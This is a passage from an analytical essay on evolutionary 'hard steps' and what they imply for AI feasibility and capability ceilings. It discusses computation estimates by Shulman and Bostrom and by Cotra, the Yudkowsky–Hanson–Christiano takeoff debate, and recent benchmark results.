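Catastrophes could weaken the limit on recent hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If a disaster can wipe out the only lineage that has made some advance, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those where the next step followed quickly. Hard steps could then be closer together than T/(n + 1), and the usual formula would underestimate their number. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of disaster, because planets with unusually long quiet periods also have more time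 to complete hard steps. For several hard steps to fit into 6 million years, disasters would have to threaten the human lineage very often, and it would have to survive them all.

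## From evolved intelligence to the feasibility of artificial intelligence

Engineers cited evolution as evidence that human-level AI is feasible long before anyone adjusted the argument to account for observation selection effects. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford, pointed out that octopuses and birds had evolved intelligence independently of us, and inferred that intelligence is easier to construct than people often assume. He compared the problem to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. When we find something that evolved, he concluded, designing an equally good version "is not an impossibly difficult task".

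In 1976, Hans Moravec thought the main obstacle to artificial intelligence was slow hardware. He estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. A reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), expressed doubt that existing ideas would be enough for human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as fast.

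Flight is a good comparison for complex cognition but a poor one for technological intelligence, because we could have found ourselves on a planet without flying animals but not on one without human intelligence. Shulman makes the same point about sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*

Moravec also claimed that if something is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature. Living cells were an obvious counterexample in 1976. Engineers can also build things that evolution has not produced. Shulman's examples include supersonic flight and nuclear fission, and in the words of the 1976 reply, "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". So even if human intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, AI might not be hard to build. That difficulty would remove one reason for optimism about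 AI, but it wouldn't be a strong reason for pessimism.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into a short form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be much faster. He allowed that someone could dispute this premise by holding that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex for us to duplicate. To answer such objections, he added to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". He said that people who believe in extraordinary luck would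 then deny the first premise instead.

This only shifts the disagreement to the role of luck. We know that evolution produced us without miracles, but we don't know how much luck it needed. An entirely mechanical process could still produce human-level intelligence on only one planet in a trillion.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. The argument from problem difficulty is about how hard it is to design intelligence by any method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about programs that repeatedly vary a population of candidate designs and keep the best, much as natural selection does.

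| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | Evolution produced human intelligence | The same |
| Ease of evolution | If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce | The same |
| Link to engineering | If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers | Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant natural selection on a human timescale |
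| Timing | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long | Included in the link above |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long | Evolutionary algorithms will produce human-level AI before long |

Both versions work only if human intelligence was easy to evolve, at least in the loose sense that it didn't take extraordinary luck. Our existence can't establish this unless we accept the self-indication assumption, so the evidence has to come mainly from other animals and the timing of evolution.

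The argument from problem difficulty also needs some reason to think that engineers can match evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of AI research. Anyone who already expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument. It is useful mainly to people who think engineers could solve the problem if it isn't too hard, and who want to know how hard it is.

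### Where the difficulty could lie

Engineers can skip many of the problems evolution had to solve. They already have computers and electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the cell's energy supply or multicellular bodies. If the origin of life or of cells with a nucleus was a hard step, intelligent life could be extremely rare even if AI is easy to build. The planetary claim can therefore be false without weakening the argument for AI much. The animal claim and the last-step claim matter more because they concern the evolution of brains.

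Shulman and Bostrom use complex cognition in other animals to narrow down where an obstacle to the evolution of intelligence could be. Crows and octopuses evolved complex cognition independently after their last common ancestor, a tiny wormlike animal, so there was probably no extreme obstacle between that animal's nervous system and their brains.

This lowers the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve, because that probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard. Suppose someone thinks there was at most one great obstacle. They see a 20 percent chance that it was in each of three places (the first nervous systems, the stretch from worms to crows, and the stretch from crows to humans) and a 40 percent chance that there was none. Ruling out the stretch from worms to crows raises the chance of no obstacle to 50 percent, but it also raises the chance of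 an obstacle in each of the other two places to 25 percent.

The obstacle could have been in the common ancestor, if some obscure feature of its nervous system was essential for later intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom think neurons might also involve a difficult design problem. Computer models predict the behavior of single neurons well, but they could be missing something subtle that matters.

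The nervous system could also have been a single-chance step, and the dates of evolutionary events would not show it. The first kind of nervous system to appear on a planet might usually be one that can't evolve into a human-level brain, and it might prevent better kinds from evolving. AI researchers could also get stuck on a poor approach, but they can abandon it more easily than animals can evolve a different kind of nervous system.

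Shulman and Bostrom's main caveat about clever animals is that their brains may not scale. Chess programs beat every human player but are hard to adapt to other kinds of thinking. Similarly, an octopus or a crow might behave intelligently because of algorithms that evolution couldn't extend to human level. We could then infer little about human-level AI from how easily those algorithms evolved. This worry is less serious for crows, whose abilities are much more general than a chess program's. But we can't rule it out, because no crow or octopus lineage has reached human level.

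The evidence from repetition doesn't cover the stretch from such animals to humans. The timing of evolution suggests that our lineage passed at most one hard step after it split from the chimpanzees'. Shulman notes that if the hard steps came early, for example in a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend, AI might go from the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee to that of a human with little warning.

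### The cost of rerunning evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computing power, so Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate the nervous systems involved. They started with insects. If all 10^19 insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5 each, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10^25. They then imagined simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

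speed needed = neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10^9

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 operations per second for a very simple model and 1.2 million for a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behavior. Treating each neuron as many connected compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more computation than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model.

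| Type of model | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neurons with many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | about 10^43 to 10^44 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end matches these inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too low. It would be right only if simulating each neuron took a thousandth of an operation per second. Shulman and Bostrom may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for simpler models twice, but they don't show the calculation.

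Correcting the error strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 could perform 10^16 operations per second, and they assumed that computers become ten times faster every 6.7 years. They wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. But a century would increase speed by almost exactly 15 orders of magnitude, just enough to reach their published lower figure of 10^31. Reaching the corrected figure of 10^34 would take about 120 years, and 10^44 nearly 190.

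Shulman and Bostrom also expected engineers to need far less computation than evolution did. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Selection can also favor less intelligence when brains need too much energy or when most animals die before they benefit from learning. An engineer could select directly for intelligence with tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would reduce the computation needed, and suggested that it could be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. That range is too wide to confirm or reject the argument from evolutionary algorithms.

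These figures also assume that one rerun would be enough. If only one in a million planets with the same early animals went on to produce human-level intelligence, an engineer who copied evolution faithfully would need about a million reruns on average, which adds six orders of magnitude to the computation required. If the chance were one in 10^1000, no computer could complete enough reruns.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

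Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) makes a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. It compares the computation needed to train such a system with several biological quantities, called anchors. The largest is the computation done by all animal brains since the earliest neurons.

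Where Shulman and Bostrom counted insect neurons, Cotra took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each one's nervous system performed about 10^4 operations per second. Together they performed 10^25 operations per second, for about 10^16 seconds:

10^25 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, while Shulman and Bostrom's are speeds for a computer that runs for a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their corrected lower figure comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations, close to Cotra's. The agreement is partly luck, because it requires the neuron models that need the least computation. With Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neurons, the total would be 3 × 10^44.

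Cotra gave only 10 percent probability to the hypothesis that training transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take about as much computation as evolution did. She gave 80 percent to her hypotheses that it would take less, and 10 percent to the possibility that it would take more than under any of her hypotheses. Like Shulman and Bostrom, she thought engineers could design cleaner tests of ability than natural selection provides. They could also use smaller populations, since the number of worms in the world depends on how many the environment can feed, not on how many an efficient search needs.

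She also cited AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. She estimated that its training took about 10^23 operations, fewer than evolution performed in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like. The comparison shows that engineers can be far more efficient on a narrow task, but AlphaStar began by imitating recorded games between people, so it didn't have to discover the game's strategies from scratch.

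*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected criticisms of the estimate, some of which would raise it and some lower it. Several critics objected that Cotra counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not the world around them. One estimated that simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10^60 operations. The simulation could probably be far less detailed, as Shulman and Bostrom had argued about realistic environments in general, but nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence. Ege Erdil argued that selection effects could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn thought evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's probability to 3 percent.

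Ahuja and Schmidt also made their own estimate by converting the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 operations. Using the brain's efficiency instead gave 6 × 10^40.

A rough check suggests that neither figure is a safe upper bound. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which it does on about 20 watts. If all the sunlight reaching Earth over 10^16 seconds had powered computation that efficiently, the total would be about 10^47 operations. Their figure for the brain therefore holds only if less than a millionth of the sunlight counts. That could be reasonable, since most sunlight never powers a nervous system, but the result then depends almost entirely on that fraction.

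### How much computation engineers have used

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, estimated that training xAI's language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. This was the largest published estimate as of September 2025. Later models may have used more, but even a run a thousand times as large would be tiny compared with any of the estimates for evolution.

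| | Total operations | Compared with training Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaStar | 10^23 | 1/5,000 |
| One human brain over 32 years (Cotra) | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, published lower figure | 3 × 10^38 | 600 billion times |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, using the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 | 40 trillion times |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |
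| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected lower figure | 3 × 10^41 | 600 trillion times |
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper figure | 3 × 10^51 | 6 trillion trillion times |

By Cotra's estimate, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution, and about 500 times as much as one human brain performs from birth to age 32. Engineers have therefore been working much closer to the scale of a lifetime of learning than to that of evolution. Cotra gave the anchor based on a human lifetime a weight of only 5 percent, partly because AI systems need far more examples than people do.

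Language models can already write essays, program computers and solve difficult mathematical problems, and their developers got this far with less than a trillionth of the computation in Cotra's anchor. Nobody has shown that a training run of this size is enough for everything humans can do. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about whether computers could repeat evolution, but developers made this progress without trying to repeat it.

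### Why engineers did not need to repeat evolution

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, broadly defends Cotra's framework but concedes that it "acts as if" AI will be developed in one particular way, when it almost certainly won't be. Chalmers had listed machine learning as a route to AI separate from artificial evolution, and developers of language models took that route.

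Part of the saving comes from the training method. Natural selection acts on random mutations and gets little information from each animal, mainly whether it survived and how many offspring it had. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error. It can improve a billion such numbers at once, while natural selection can favor a mutation only after it has affected survival or reproduction.

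A larger advantage is that human intelligence already exists. Engineers can study brains, and Chalmers argued separately that they could eventually copy one in enough detail to reproduce its behavior. That argument would work even if human intelligence had evolved only once in the universe. Engineers can also use what human brains have produced, such as the text that language models mainly learn by predicting, most of which people wrote. By Cotra's figures, a person reading nonstop would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

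All that text contains the results of a search that evolution and human culture already carried out. Our ancestors had to evolve brains capable of inventing language, number systems, scientific methods and computer programs, and people then took many generations to invent them. A model trained on the results doesn't have to invent any of it. In terms of Hanson's locks, its developers copied the combinations from someone who had already opened them, so their speed is not evidence of how long the original search took.

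Success with AI is therefore weak evidence that human intelligence was easy to evolve. It is evidence only if AI is more likely to succeed when human intelligence evolved easily than when it evolved by great luck. The two chances may be similar, because in both cases people exist to write text and build computers. If engineers had a 90 percent chance of succeeding in either case, their success would not change the odds that evolution was easy. If the chance was 90 percent after easy evolution and 60 percent after lucky evolution, success would raise those odds by half.

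A modest increase like that may be justified. Neural networks use fairly simple learning rules, and their success makes it less likely that intelligence depends on an intricate mechanism in biological neurons. But their success provides little evidence about how hard it was for language or cumulative culture to begin, because the products of both are in the training data. If the origin of either was the rare step in our lineage, developers of language models did not have to reproduce it.

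Some systems learn without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but its developers gave it the rules, a clear definition of winning and a method for searching through possible moves. Developers also train language models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This can take a model beyond the examples it has seen, but developers normally start with a model that has already learned from human text.

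A better test of how easily intelligence evolves would exclude human-made data. Researchers could start with simple networks in many different artificial worlds and see whether any develop language or tools that keep improving over generations. If this happened often and with modest computation, it would be real evidence that the last step is easy, provided the worlds had not been designed to produce that result. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the step is hard, since even the largest training runs use trillions of times less computation than most estimates of what evolution used.

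## What each explanation predicts about limits on AI capability

The reasons other animals never developed technology might also indicate where AI progress will slow down. A capability ceiling is a level of ability beyond which further optimization of an AI system brings little or no gain. A stall is a pause in progress that lasts until someone supplies a missing component.

The four explanations for why we know of only one species with human-level intelligence (improbable innovation, cost, preemption and lost evidence) concern animals that never reached that level, or that reached it and disappeared. They can therefore point to obstacles below human level but give little information about what lies above it. The claim that there is a ceiling just above human level needs separate evidence, such as a reason our own lineage could not have gone further.

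### Deriving the predictions

If strong selection readily produces human-level intelligence from many starting points, as defenders of convergence claim, engineers should be able to produce it by several unrelated methods, much as Moravec argued in 1976 from octopuses and birds. But human level would be an endpoint only if every lineage stopped there because of the same limit.

Camera eyes have a limit of this kind. Light spreads as it passes through an opening, so the smallest angle an eye can resolve is about:

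angle = 1.22 × wavelength / width of the pupil

For green light and a 3-millimeter pupil, diffraction prevents an eye from resolving angles smaller than about 0.8 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). People with good eyesight resolve about 1 arcminute, and no animal with a pupil that size could do much better, whatever its ancestry. The limit shrinks as the opening widens, so a space telescope with a 3-meter mirror, a thousand times as wide as the pupil, can resolve angles a thousand times smaller.

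The lineages that separately evolved complex cognition cluster around the abilities of apes and crows. If repeated outcomes marked a ceiling, it would be at that level, but our ancestors went past it. Only one lineage has reached human level, so there are no repeated outcomes to suggest a shared limit there.

The improbable-innovation explanation predicts a stall in AI capability. A system that learns without human examples might become as capable as a crow or an ape, then improve little as developers add computing power, until it or its designers find the innovation. Systems trained on human work can avoid that stall because their data contains what the innovation produced. They might still stall later, near the level of the data, if learning from human work doesn't give them the ability that produced it.

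Erden (2025) describes a similar barrier in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* without connecting it to rare steps in evolution. Erden argues that no model can learn from data that doesn't exist, which may not matter for routine work but seriously hinders expanding knowledge. However, a system can produce some of the missing data itself by running experiments or checking its own attempts.

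Cost predicts a limit that moves. Suppose a brain of size x brings an animal a benefit of b × ln(x), so each doubling helps by the same amount, and each unit of brain costs c. The net benefit is then:

b × ln(x) − c × x

Selection would enlarge the brain until x = b/c. This limit depends on c, so halving c doubles the size at which growth stops. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data center can supply more than a million times as much power. By this formula, a million times the hardware would add about 14 × b to the benefit, with each tenfold increase adding the same 2.3 × b. AI capability would therefore have no upper limit, but each equal gain would require more additional hardware than the last.

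The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. This bodily limit would explain why people with heads three times as large never evolved, even if such heads would have made them superintelligent. He doubts human heads are right at this limit, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. In any case, an AI system can expand onto new hardware.

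Preemption gives no reason to expect a limit on AI capability. If humans kept other species from developing technology, the lack of rivals is due to competition rather than the difficulty of evolving intelligence. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company or system that stops others from catching up, which would limit how many advanced systems exist but not how capable they can become. If evidence of other technological species has been lost, technological intelligence evolved more often than we know, so this explanation doesn't predict a limit either. It might suggest that technological species don't last long.

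The last column of the table separates published arguments from inferences that follow from the explanations.

| Explanation | Systems trained without human examples | Systems trained on human work | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Reach human level by several methods, with no ceiling there unless all lineages share a limit | The same | Moravec published the argument that intelligence is easier to build than people assume; the condition for a ceiling is inferred |
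| Improbable innovation | Stall below human level until someone finds the missing change | Perhaps stall near the level of the data | Inferred, though Erden published the data barrier |
| Cost | A limit that rises with energy and hardware | The same | Partly published by Yudkowsky; the general rule is inferred |
| Preemption | No ceiling | No ceiling | Inferred |
| Lost evidence | No ceiling | No ceiling | Inferred |

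### The step from ape to human

Humans took about 6 million years to evolve from apes, and our brains are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in the brain's algorithms. He argues that the size of an organ can evolve quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, our ancestors would have become human much sooner.

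He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He expects that if a process as inefficient as natural selection kept getting good returns, researchers will do at least as well, and AI systems that improve themselves will do much better.

Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection should favor a smaller brain that does the same work. Hominin brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

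In the formula for net benefit, if benefits rise with the logarithm of the brain's effective size, a more efficient brain should stay the same size, because b/c doesn't change. Greater efficiency makes brains grow only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. But b and c probably did change in hominins. Richer food and more help with the young would have lowered c by making a large brain easier to sustain, and a more complicated social life could have raised b by making it more useful. Either change would enlarge the brain even if returns diminished sharply.

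There is also a selection effect. If the returns to intelligence in our lineage had run out early, we would not be here to study its fossils. We would therefore expect to see good returns up to human level, and the fossil record doesn't show what happens beyond that level.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, the economist who proposed the lock-picking comparison. Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones, with each invention helping people make others. He gives culture much of the credit for human success. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he thinks the research on human uniqueness suggests that language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements, without a clear difference in architecture.

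In notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson observes that complex systems such as economies, ecosystems and software usually improve through many small changes to their details, and he thinks the brain is probably similar. If so, a single AI system would be unlikely to pull far ahead because of one insight. Hanson also says in *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list discussion, that one person innovates so slowly compared with the whole economy that most innovation comes from ideas people share. An AI system would need an enormous advantage to make up for working alone.

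Yudkowsky replies that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual work. He says they would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. This is a good reason to think that numbers and communication aren't enough, but it doesn't show how much a smarter individual would add to a civilization that already has culture.

The two views are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p and passes it to one other, the average number of individuals who have it before it is lost, including the inventor, is:

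1 / (1 − p)

With 90 percent accuracy the skill reaches 10 individuals, with 95 percent it reaches 20, and with 99 percent it reaches 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture accumulate much faster. This would fit both Yudkowsky's claim that a small change in the brain can have a large effect and Hanson's claim that the effect works through culture.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different explanation in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*: "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". He argued that evolution had mostly not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology or accumulating culture, so we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes could make them much better at both. Selection acts on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge to the next generation, even though it benefits the whole group.

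AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily than it did in evolution. If he is right, the long wait for a technological species is weak evidence of a hard step. A system trained without human examples might get past the level of an ape once its developers rewarded the right abilities.

In a discussion of the essay with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained ability in many areas at once (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Brains selected for making hand axes and outwitting other people were good enough for nuclear engineering. He concluded that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can greatly widen its abilities. His argument shows that such a change exists, but not that it is easy to find. He allowed that systems trained by gradient descent might improve somewhat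 more smoothly because they can absorb many shallow patterns.

Ngo examined two assumptions behind Christiano's argument. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more useful. He very roughly estimated a 50 percent chance that the first is true and a 30 percent chance that the second is. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent.

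Ngo's doubts about developers have some basis in history. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limitations of neural networks, AI researchers dismissed the networks' potential for years. Developers also don't fully understand the networks they train. They may reward whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader ability follows, which would repeat the situation Christiano attributes to evolution.

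The claim that evolution missed an easy opportunity is also uncertain. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that about 10 percent of neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond similarly when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches one. If monkeys already have this many neurons for imitation, it is strange that they haven't gained more from culture. But monkeys are generally poor imitators, so these neurons may mainly do something else.

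Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what each generation learns is lost at death in other species, so only genes carry information forward. Culture let humans pass on what they learned. AI developers already pass data, code and trained networks from one system to the next, so AI may not have a jump in capability ahead of it like the one culture gave humans.

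Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will improve and whether one system could pull ahead of the rest. None of their arguments gives a reason to expect AI to stop improving at human level.

### Arguments for a ceiling near human level

Yudkowsky describes one argument for a limit on AI capability so that he can respond to it. In this argument, humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't, perhaps mostly because humans crossed thresholds that a species can cross only once. They became able to accumulate knowledge over centuries and to grasp abstractions such as algebra. If these were the main gains, a better brain might add much less than the step from ape to human did.

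In one version, a civilization's achievements depend on how much of its members' thinking accumulates, and going from none to 1 percent might help more than going from 1 to 99 percent. The copying formula gives the opposite result, because going from no copying to 1 percent accuracy makes the chain only 1 percent longer, while going from 90 to 99 percent makes it ten times as long. Software can copy itself almost perfectly, so AI might still gain a great deal from better sharing if the knowledge it keeps leads to further discoveries.

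Yudkowsky replies that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came much later. He also doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed every important threshold.

Another argument for a ceiling is based on the fact that even simple computers can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, human-level minds can similarly think about anything thinkable, so nothing can be more generally intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky answers that an immortal person with endless paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Even if two minds can do the same things in principle, there is also no limit on how much faster or better one could do them than the other.

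In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, a 2024 essay in Philosophy Now, Miles argues that no evolved species anywhere can be more intelligent than humans. In his account, smarter primates are better at cheating, so their groups have to stay small to remain stable, and this limits how intelligent they can become. Language and shared ideas let our ancestors live in much larger groups. But once culture held these groups together, Miles says, natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped rising.

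His last step doesn't follow. Natural selection continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have, and culture can create such differences. For example, some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults after people began keeping dairy animals. Hominin brains also kept growing long after the first stone tools, and they grew faster in later species, as Püschel and colleagues found.

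Even if selection for intelligence did stop, this would explain why evolution produced nothing smarter without implying that nothing smarter is possible. Miles doesn't claim that the same limit applies to AI. He is concerned instead that advanced AI would probably lack compassion.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human level, but doubts that self-improving systems would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that discoveries usually get harder as a field uses up the easy ones. For example, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but semiconductor research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to spend far more to maintain the pace.

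Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a share f of a program's running time can be made s times faster and the rest can't, the whole program speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If one part of a program takes up 90 percent of its running time, making that part 100 times faster makes the whole program only about 9 times faster, and no improvement to that part can make the program more than 10 times faster. AI research could be limited in the same way if systems write code almost instantly but still have to wait for experiments or new chips.

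His other main evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance on tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. Chess and Go programs also passed the best human players while this pattern held. Diminishing returns can make progress slow and expensive without stopping it at human level.

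Thorstad's arguments count strongly against assuming that AI will improve explosively, but they don't show that there is a limit near human ability. A reply in Econlib's *Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky’s debate on the future of superintelligence* offers some evidence against such a limit. People's intelligence correlates with brain size, and a system with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range. The evidence is weak because the correlation is only about 0.3 and childhood nutrition could explain part of it. Whales also show that a larger brain isn't enough to produce greater intelligence.

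### What current systems have achieved

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules and goal the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 percent when the foundation released the test in March. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

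The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information in the model's context. So human engineers supplied part of what the model needed for the higher score.

Much of the gap to human level closed in the six months after the March results, which could have looked like a stall well below that level. This is evidence against a lasting obstacle, at least for systems trained on human data. It doesn't show whether developers found one missing ingredient or made many ordinary improvements. The test also can't reveal a ceiling above human level, because nothing can score more than 100 percent.

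Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was similarly fast. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the only problem no AI had yet solved. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. Epoch now considers the test too easy to distinguish the best models.

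METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR later made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent.

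*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so if scores now seemed to level off, it would be hard to tell whether the models or the tasks had reached their limit.

The steep rise up to that point doesn't guarantee further growth, because a trend that fits the past well can still fail to show when growth will slow. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 model that extended the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

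Results on open-ended research are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A trial of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) likewise reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though other measures have risen quickly.

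These findings are consistent with AI capability stalling near the level of the human data it learns from. Published papers and code contain many examples of good engineering, but they leave out much of how researchers choose a question or recognize a weak result. However, the findings come from only two case studies, and newer models have since appeared. The agents may also have had too little feedback to learn research judgment, and developers could fix that without finding anything like a rare evolutionary innovation.

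Recent work in mathematics suggests that AI capability depends partly on feedback. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. If the new theorems hold up, the model has gone beyond the results in its training data. But while a computer can check a formal proof, no program can reliably judge whether a research question was worth asking.

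### Why human data weakens these tests

High scores by models trained on human work are weak evidence about how hard the last evolutionary step was, because the training data already contains the products of that step. A system that learned without human examples would provide much better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system had a 50 percent chance of reaching human level if the step was easy, but only a 5 percent chance if it was a rare accident. If the two explanations started out equally likely, success would raise the probability that the step was easy to 91 percent, and failure would lower it to about 34 percent.

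A model can also outperform the people whose work it learned from without any new kind of ability. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. It reached a rating of about 1500 when it consistently chose the moves to which it assigned the highest probability.

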